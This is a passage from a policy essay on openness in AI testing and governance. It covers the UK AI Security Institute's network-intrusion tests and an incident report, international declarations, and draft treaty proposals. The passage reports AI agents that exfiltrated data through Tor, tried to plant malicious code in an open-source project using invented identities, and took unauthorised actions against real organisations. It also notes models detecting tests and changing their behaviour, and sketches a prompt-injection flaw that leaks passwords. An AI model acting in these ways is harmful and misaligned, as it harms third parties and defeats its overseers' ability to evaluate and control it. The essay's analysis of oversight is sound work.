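On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Earlier simulations contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one had none. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newest model's median successful run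 took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Publishing the cost helps companies estimate how many attackers could afford such an attempt.

AISI was open about its mistakes. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that AISI also disclosed a configuration error, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though no passwords. The extra access weakens the result, because getting into a network is often a large part of an attack.

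AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the evaluation, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, though it said in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expected to test other developers' models later.

The public also had to wait for the results, which appeared about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had tested the model from 10 to 13 November, about a week before the launch. It needed time to check its findings, but companies could have learned from a short notice on launch day that the model had broken into a well-defended network.

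AISI withholds more when a finding could help someone cause harm. A *New York Times* reporter watched its testers persuade a model to give a recipe for a lethal mixture, and the newspaper agreed not to name the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The testers tell companies about such flaws so the companies can fix them. Withholding the model's name is sensible until the flaw is fixed, but after that it mainly protects the company's reputation.

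### When the institute's own test went wrong

In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own, had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

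In August, AISI published its *Incident Report* on a test it had run 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI admitted that staff had given the agents open internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and had sometimes worded the task so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

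AISI handled this incident much better than the OPCW handled the Douma dispute. Within weeks, it named the models, counted the failures and explained its part in them. It also said it would ask METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review the incident independently, although the two had not yet agreed on the review's scope. The review will be more convincing if METR can see every transcript and publish its conclusions without AISI's approval.

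### Freedom of information and Parliament

AISI describes itself as a research organisation within a government department, for example on the page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Britain's Freedom of Information Act therefore applies to it, and anyone in the world can send it a request. The department normally has 20 working days to reply. If it refuses, the requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. The Commissioner can read the withheld material and order its release. Ministers can veto a disclosure order in some cases.

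The exemptions cover much of what AISI knows. It can withhold information if disclosing it would harm a company's commercial interests or national security, but it must weigh the public interest in both cases. Information a company supplied in confidence has stronger protection, although the courts consider the public interest when they decide whether a duty of confidence applies.

The strictest exemption covers anything that came from or relates to the intelligence agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, so its comments on the design would be exempt even if they were harmless.

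Parliament can question AISI too, but it has no specialist committee to do so. In July 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute. Almost two months later, the committee's chair complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had only just responded, and had offered a date when members would be away. The chair said this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The year before, Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, had promised to keep both Houses informed about the institute's work.

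### Access that others can withdraw

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. The minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

The weakness of this arrangement became obvious after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. De Zoete wrote to Byrne that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

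Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official as saying "they're American companies and this has been our policy". The request is much like the third-party rule in intelligence because one government decides whether another country's experts may see the evidence.

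The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November show that AISI again had early access to at least one important American model. But when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced new tests in October, he cautioned that people who rely on someone else's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list every model under evaluation.

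An evaluator in this position has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 weeks after AISI's incident report, which mostly concerned Mythos 5. There is no evidence that the report was the cause, and Anthropic's restriction applied to every foreign organisation. But outsiders would find it hard to tell if a company had retaliated, or if AISI had softened a report to prevent retaliation.

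AISI could reduce this suspicion by publishing a list of the major models it has tested before release and those it asked for but did not get. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 only from the press and a letter to a committee. Such a list would not have to reveal how any model works. AISI could also publish the terms on which companies grant access, including whether they may request changes to a report.

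### The UN panel and its independence

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has much weaker grounds for secrecy than a body that tests unreleased models, because its 40 members review existing research and do not inspect companies. Finlay (2026) reports in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the UN General Assembly created the panel and that the panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

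A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the report had not shown the panel to be independent of either companies or governments. The report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. But the researchers pointed out that the report gave no amounts or conditions and did not say how much of the support was in money. The panel had also published no declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that none of this was evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

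The panel's members make their disclosures to the UN privately, so readers cannot use them to find out whether an expert on a company's models has worked for that company. The panel does at least name its members, unlike the WHO's emergency committee in 2009.

Other bodies handle experts' declarations of interests in different ways. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of them, while the UN's climate panel has a standing committee that reviews them in confidence. The AI Act requires the experts who advise the AI Office to publish theirs, and the UN's AI panel has no obvious reason to do less. If a member objects to revealing the exact value of an investment, the panel could publish the company's name and a broad range for the value.

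The Umeå researchers also criticised how the panel handled disagreement. The panel's mandate includes recording where scientists disagree, but it presented a broad consensus in its report and said only that "no member endorses every point". Readers therefore cannot tell whether two members had minor reservations about one sentence or half the panel doubted a main conclusion.

The researchers want the panel to publish minority views and records of its deliberations. Publishing minority views seems right, but publishing the records is riskier because some members might conform more, as happened at the Federal Reserve. The panel could instead publish the number of dissenters and their reasons without naming them, much as the American biosecurity board did for the bird flu papers.

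They also criticize the panel for relying heavily on figures from developers and people close to them, even though it had warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel may have had little choice, because it cannot demand access to a model. It could still label each important claim with who produced the evidence and whether anyone independent had checked it.

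Independence from governments is harder to assess. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, and Tucker and colleagues could not establish whether the AI panel's reports go through a similar process. The AI panel's secretariat is in a UN office that has its own policy goals. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between that office and the scientific work, and pooled funding so that no donor pays for a particular report.

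Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as the critics' article discloses. The article also names the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation as funders of their laboratory, without giving amounts. That level of disclosure is normal for an opinion article, but a panel that advises every government should meet a higher standard.

The panel does not appear to have replied publicly or to have since released the missing information. Outsiders cannot force it to release the information, because the UN Secretariat has no procedure for the public to request documents.

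### The international network's joint tests

Government testing bodies also work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In January 2026, a minister told Parliament that the network had ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore, and that AISI had coordinated it since the previous December (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

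The network's joint tests have mostly produced advice on how to test. In one exercise, members checked two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They translated thousands of prompts to find out whether safeguards that worked in English failed in other languages, and compared automated scoring with human judgement. In a later exercise, they tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of private information. The published report concentrated on problems with the tests and avoided ranking the models.

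Publishing methods lets outsiders repeat a test and find its faults. The network is far more open about this work than the Five Eyes oversight council is about its own. But these exercises involved little that a company or government would want to hide, so they do not show how the network would handle a dangerous result from an unreleased model.

Finlay suggests linking the institutes' work to the UN panel, which could give the panel evidence that did not come from developers. However, an institute that tested a model in confidence would need the developer's permission to share anything unpublished, so the panel might receive only what was already public.

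### Who decides what is sensitive?

Governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call, on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. The signatories agreed to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared public repository. The full text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), says this could include testing methods, risk assessments and the results of stress tests.

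Even the number of signatories is unclear. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies; it omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adds Sakana AI. Both list OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The declaration does not define "sensitive" or specify who decides what qualifies, so whoever holds a finding will presumably decide whether to publish it. A company could call a failed test commercially sensitive, or a government could call it a security matter. An institute that needed the company's cooperation for its next test would have little reason to object.

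Suppose testers need six hours to get a recipe for a toxic gas out of a model, and the company takes five weeks to fix the problem. A general label for this evaluation can hide several separate facts, and the case for secrecy differs for each.

| Finding | Who might call it sensitive | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe | Everyone | Withhold it |
| The prompts that defeated the safeguards | The company and the testers | Withhold them while they or close variants still work |
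| The model's name | The company | Publish it after the fix or a fixed deadline, whichever comes first |
| The six hours of testing | The company | Publish with the name |
| The five weeks before the fix | The company | Publish with the name |

Security researchers already use deadlines like this, often 90 days, for flaws in ordinary software. Some flaws in AI models may have no quick fix, so a company should be able to get more time if it convinces an outside body, such as an institute in another signatory country, that publication would cause a specific harm.

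The declaration calls for less openness about incidents than about evaluations. It encourages companies and governments to share information about serious incidents with one another, but does not mention telling the public. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, but do not specify to whom. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help if a company hides a finding, but the declaration sets no deadline for creating them.

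Most criticism has focused on enforcement. According to Stanciuc, CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who agreed with the declaration's contents but said it would "never work" without regulators to follow up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it is unclear how far the commitments can work without wider support, especially from the United States and China.

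These critics are right that nobody can punish a signatory that publishes nothing. A voluntary repository could still do some good if absences were visible, as they are when a country's nuclear safety report is missing from the IAEA's website. Signatories would have to list every evaluation they completed, including those whose results they withheld, and explain why they withheld each one. If they list only what they choose to publish, readers will not know whether a model passed other tests, failed them or was never given them.

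### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have a separate arrangement. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would have a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Neither government appears to have explained publicly what counts as an incident, or promised to tell anyone else when it uses the channel.

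The messages themselves should be confidential. A government that discovers one of its AI agents inside a foreign power station needs to warn the other side at once, and it may hesitate if the warning will be made public. Publishing the details could also show other attackers how to get in.

The two governments could still publish how many times they used the channel each year, and describe an incident after both have fixed the weakness. They also need a rule for incidents that threaten other countries, like the rule Article 11 of the International Health Regulations sets for outbreaks. If an AI agent escaped in America or China and reached computers in Kenya, no known rule would require either government to use what it had learned through the channel to warn Kenya.

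## Proposals for an international AI agency: the openness they would require

Kenya would have a stronger claim to be warned about AI incidents if it belonged to an international body that received reports of them. Its president, William Ruto, was on the first list of signatories to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal led by Norway and Finland and published on 21 September. The list had 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories asked UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They also wanted "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" but did not specify who would receive the reports, so governments could meet this request by exchanging them in confidence.

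On 13 October about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a letter with a more specific proposal for an international body. It would set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which they think should eventually be public, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compared the idea to independent investigations of air accidents, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*.

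Under aviation rules, a country that investigates an air crash must publish its final report, within 12 months if possible. If the report takes longer, the country must issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash. The rules also restrict the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements. An AI registry could similarly publish a short entry soon after an incident and a full account by a fixed date, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.

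Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The signatories partly agree, and called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. A registry would be useful even if LeCun is right, because other laboratories can avoid an engineering mistake after reading about it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. But developers send their incident reports to the EU's AI Office, and these reports help people outside the EU only if the office passes on a warning.

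The main obstacle is the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Neither the United States nor China was among the Call's first signatories. Without American cooperation, an international body could set standards and collect reports from other countries, but it could not inspect an American data centre.

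### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full draft treaty with commentary. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and require approval for runs above 10²². Nearly all AI chips would have to be in monitored data centres. An inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would enforce these limits under an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Either country could veto the inspectorate's decisions.

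The draft protects the secrets of inspected countries in several ways. Under Article IV, a country planning a run above the lower threshold must show the inspectorate all its training code and data, but inspectors work under supervision and may not take data out of the building. Article VII allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. During a short-notice inspection under Article X, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement.

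Article X also requires the inspectorate to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. If India let inspectors into a national laboratory, it would be sharing their findings with two powerful rivals. The draft is inconsistent about whether this includes the models themselves. The inspectorate may ask for copies of a model during and after training, which Article X would require it to pass on, but under Article XIII countries will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Scher and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing would each insist on doing their own analysis. They are probably right, but giving both countries everything would leave others little reason to trust the inspectorate as the kind of vault that Carnegie and Carson recommend.

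According to the commentary, IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but no article of the draft makes leaking a crime. Revealing a whistleblower's identity without authorisation would, however, violate the agreement. Whistleblowers would get strong protection, including asylum for themselves and their families, and confidentiality contracts could not be used to silence them.

However, this protection covers only people who report to the coalition or a member government. Someone who went to a newspaper after the inspectorate had ignored a warning would not be protected. The report must also concern a violation of the agreement or a serious risk of human extinction. An inspector who thought colleagues had wrongly accused a country would probably not qualify, although the Douma dispute showed how badly an inspectorate can handle that kind of dissent.

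| Audience | What the draft provides | Where the draft is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected country | Protection for its secrets, a say in who carries out short-notice inspections, and notice of another member's concerns | Any right to see the evidence or the inspectors' report |
| United States and China | Everything the inspectorate receives or produces | How this fits with the promise to protect other countries' models |
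| Other members | Possibly summaries of model tests, and sensitive information if the Council invites them to a discussion | Regular reports on whether members are complying |
| Independent reviewers | Nothing | Any auditor, court or ombudsman to check the inspectorate |
| Public | A statement from any member that takes "protective action", and other information if the Director-General thinks it may reduce the risk of extinction | Annual reports, requests for documents and appeals |

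The gaps matter most when a country uses force. Article XII lets members take protective actions, from sabotage to military strikes, if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The attacker must publish a statement giving its purpose, its targets and when it will stop, but it does not have to publish any evidence. The United States and China sit on the Council that reviews the action, and both must agree to its decisions, so either could block criticism of its own attack. After a strike, the public might know as little as it did when Israel bombed Osirak. The treaty should at least let an independent reviewer read the evidence and publish a conclusion about whether it justified the attack.

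The draft does not require the inspectorate to publish changes to its rules. In an emergency, the Director-General could make immediate 30-day changes to the training limits, the permitted number of unmonitored chips or the boundaries of banned research. At first, anyone could keep up to 16 unmonitored Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think this limit might have to fall to eight. If it fell without an announcement, a university with 12 unmonitored chips could break the rules without knowing it.

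Publishing the research rules in full would be riskier than publishing a limit on chips, because a precise list of forbidden ideas could show a secret project which ones were worth trying. The inspectorate could instead publish the general categories and answer researchers' questions individually.

Scher and colleagues respond to the tension between secrecy and disclosure by pointing out that the IAEA publishes detailed reports despite its confidentiality rule. The IAEA publishes such reports on Iran, but not on most other countries.

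### An agency built in phases

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an agency that would grow more slowly and would promote AI as well as monitor it. National institutes would first test models and then share data and methods. Governments would agree on common standards at AI summits. The agency would start to check whether companies and countries followed the standards only after that, and inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield points out that the IAEA did not agree on its inspection model until 13 years after its founding.

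Much of the early monitoring would use public documents. The agency could check whether companies had published the safety policies they had promised, then compare these policies with the findings of independent auditors. Later inspections would cover only the largest groups of chips and could be limited to checking a random sample for tampering. Belfield wants to avoid the kind of opposition that arose in the 1990s, when American drug companies, trying to protect their trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

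| Audience | What Belfield suggests | Where his account of the agency is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected company or country | Narrow inspections and remote checks that do not reveal what the chips are computing | How it could see or challenge a finding |
| Member states | Test results and other data, through secure systems | Which members could see what |
| Independent reviewers | A role in auditing companies | Who would audit the agency |
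| Public | Probably test results with some details removed | Any duty to publish, deadline or right to request documents |

Belfield expects, but does not require, the institutes to share their test results at least with partners in confidence, and probably with the public. Critics say governments do not agree enough about AI's dangers to create an agency, and he replies that tests will provide the missing evidence. Sharing therefore matters to his case, because test results cannot persuade a government outside the group if it never sees them.

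Belfield would also support the agency with a separate agreement that stopped members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that did not meet its standards. He thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China. A country that lost access to the chips would have good reason to suspect political motives, so the agency should publish its criteria and give the country reasons for the decision, as European judges required in Kadi's case.

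### The offer of 1946

The United States proposed a far more ambitious exchange of secrets in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. That March, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, published a plan by a panel of experts under David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors could not reliably police rival national nuclear programmes. It recommended an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. The authority's staff would also do research, to know as much as the people they were checking.

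The United States would release its knowledge in stages. Negotiators would first get enough information to discuss the plan. The authority would receive much more when it was ready to start work, though the United States could hold back the most sensitive information for longer. The panel expected that no secrets about atomic energy would remain once the plan was fully working.

Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN in June. He added that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an effective system of control was in place.

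Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months, then arrange controls. The Soviet Union objected that under Baruch's plan it would have to open its territory and reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had the bomb. It also refused to give up its veto. The Americans replied that if they destroyed their bombs first, nobody could check whether another country was building its own.

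Both sides had a point, because whichever disclosed or disarmed first would take a serious risk. But a different order might not have produced an agreement, since the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb, which it tested in 1949. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission supported the American plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

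Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their treaty. The United States and China would begin with limited declarations about chips and research. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on the purpose, capabilities, hardware and location of their most important AI systems, and agree on binding limits later. This avoids part of the Soviet objection because both countries would disclose similar information at the same time. Other countries would be in a weaker position because, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, they would have to register their larger groups of chips with an inspectorate that the United States and China controlled.

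The 1946 panel expected secrecy to decrease as international control grew, but the superintelligence treaty would create new secrets by restricting research. Guards can protect uranium even after everyone understands the physics, but a method for training powerful AI on far fewer chips could let a developer avoid monitoring altogether.

### What outsiders could count

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that inspectors cannot measure intelligence the way they weigh uranium. When the IAEA reports the size of Iran's uranium stock, independent experts can estimate how many bombs Iran could make from it. A trained model is a file that someone can copy while leaving the original intact, and there is no comparable unit for measuring how dangerous it is.

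Belfield replies that training an advanced model still requires very large amounts of equipment and electricity. If recent trends continue, he says, the largest training runs in 2030 could use five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Scher and colleagues add that satellites can detect data centres with more than 10,000 H100 chips. If an agency published a list of the largest sites, outsiders could use commercial satellite images to look for any it had missed. Military sites might need an exemption, but the locations of many commercial sites are already public.

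The number of chips becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. If a dangerous ability requires 10²⁴ operations today, it would require about 1.2 × 10²² after four years and 4 × 10²¹ after five. A training run of that last size would fall below the draft treaty's reporting threshold, and 16 H100s could finish it in about three days. The draft therefore also restricts research, which inspectors would have to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers.

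Testing models directly is also problematic because recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. He argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this, so disclosure becomes less useful as systems become more capable. He presents this as a hypothesis because he rated the cases himself and cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

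Rost gives a good reason to distrust a single test score, but not to keep the test secret. An agency could publish the test conditions, the failed runs and any signs that the model recognised the test. Other researchers could then judge how far to trust the result and try to repeat it. Outsiders cannot measure a model's abilities as they would a stock of uranium, so they need to know more about how the agency reached its conclusion.

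### A dangerous flaw that nobody has fixed

Suppose an agency discovers that a popular AI assistant follows instructions hidden in web pages, including one that makes it send its user's passwords to a stranger. Hospitals, banks and small businesses around the world use the assistant. The developer needs 42 days to fix the flaw.

Criminals may already have found the flaw, and publishing it immediately would let people protect themselves by disconnecting the assistant from their accounts. Publicity would also press the developer to work quickly, and it would prevent an agency that depends on the developer's cooperation from quietly giving the developer more time. The agency could leave out the hidden instruction, but even a general warning would show attackers where to look.

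Alternatively, the agency could confidentially notify the developer and the operators of essential services, then publish after a deadline so that the information does not stay secret indefinitely. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a national version of the first step, in which developers must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Its definition of an incident includes any event that weakens a claim in the national security case for an AI system, so a serious flaw could count before anyone had exploited it. An international agency could warn countries that use a model but have no authority over its developer.

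Silence means that the agency tells only the developer about a flaw and sets no deadline. The case for it is strongest when users can do nothing about the flaw. For example, if a model that anyone can download explains how to make a virus more contagious, the developer cannot recall the existing copies. A public warning would help attackers find the method without helping potential victims protect themselves.

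For the password flaw, the best choice depends on when criminals discover it. Suppose that once they know about it, users lose $10 million a day if nobody is protected, $5 million if the essential services have disconnected the assistant, and $2 million after a public warning. Assume also that publication immediately tells criminals about the flaw. With these invented numbers, the total losses before the fix would be:

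| When criminals find the flaw without a public warning | Publish at once | Confidential notice | Silence | Confidential notice, then publish when attacks begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agency does | $84 million | $210 million | $420 million | $84 million |
| After 14 days | $84 million | $140 million | $280 million | $56 million |
| After 35 days | $84 million | $35 million | $70 million | $14 million |
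| Not before the fix | $84 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In this example, giving confidential notice and then publishing when attacks begin is never worse than the other choices. But this assumes that the agency notices the first attack immediately, and each day's delay would add $3 million. The notice could also leak, as the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran regularly do. The agency should therefore tell hospitals and banks what to disconnect without revealing the hidden instruction.

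The totals also don't show who bears the risk. Small businesses that aren't told of the danger keep using the assistant. This is a strong reason to set a short deadline, and to publish at once if the agency cannot reliably detect attacks.

The draft treaty would handle this case badly. The United States and China would receive full details of the flaw, which their intelligence services could exploit, while a hospital in Kenya might hear nothing. The Director-General could inform the public only if disclosure may reduce the chance of human extinction, and stolen passwords would probably not qualify. Belfield's proposal would allow more to be published but sets no deadline.

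Either agency would need a rule that details of an unfixed flaw go only to the people who have to fix it, even if member governments ask for them. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret indefinitely should need an independent reviewer's agreement, and it should publish how many flaws it is withholding this way.
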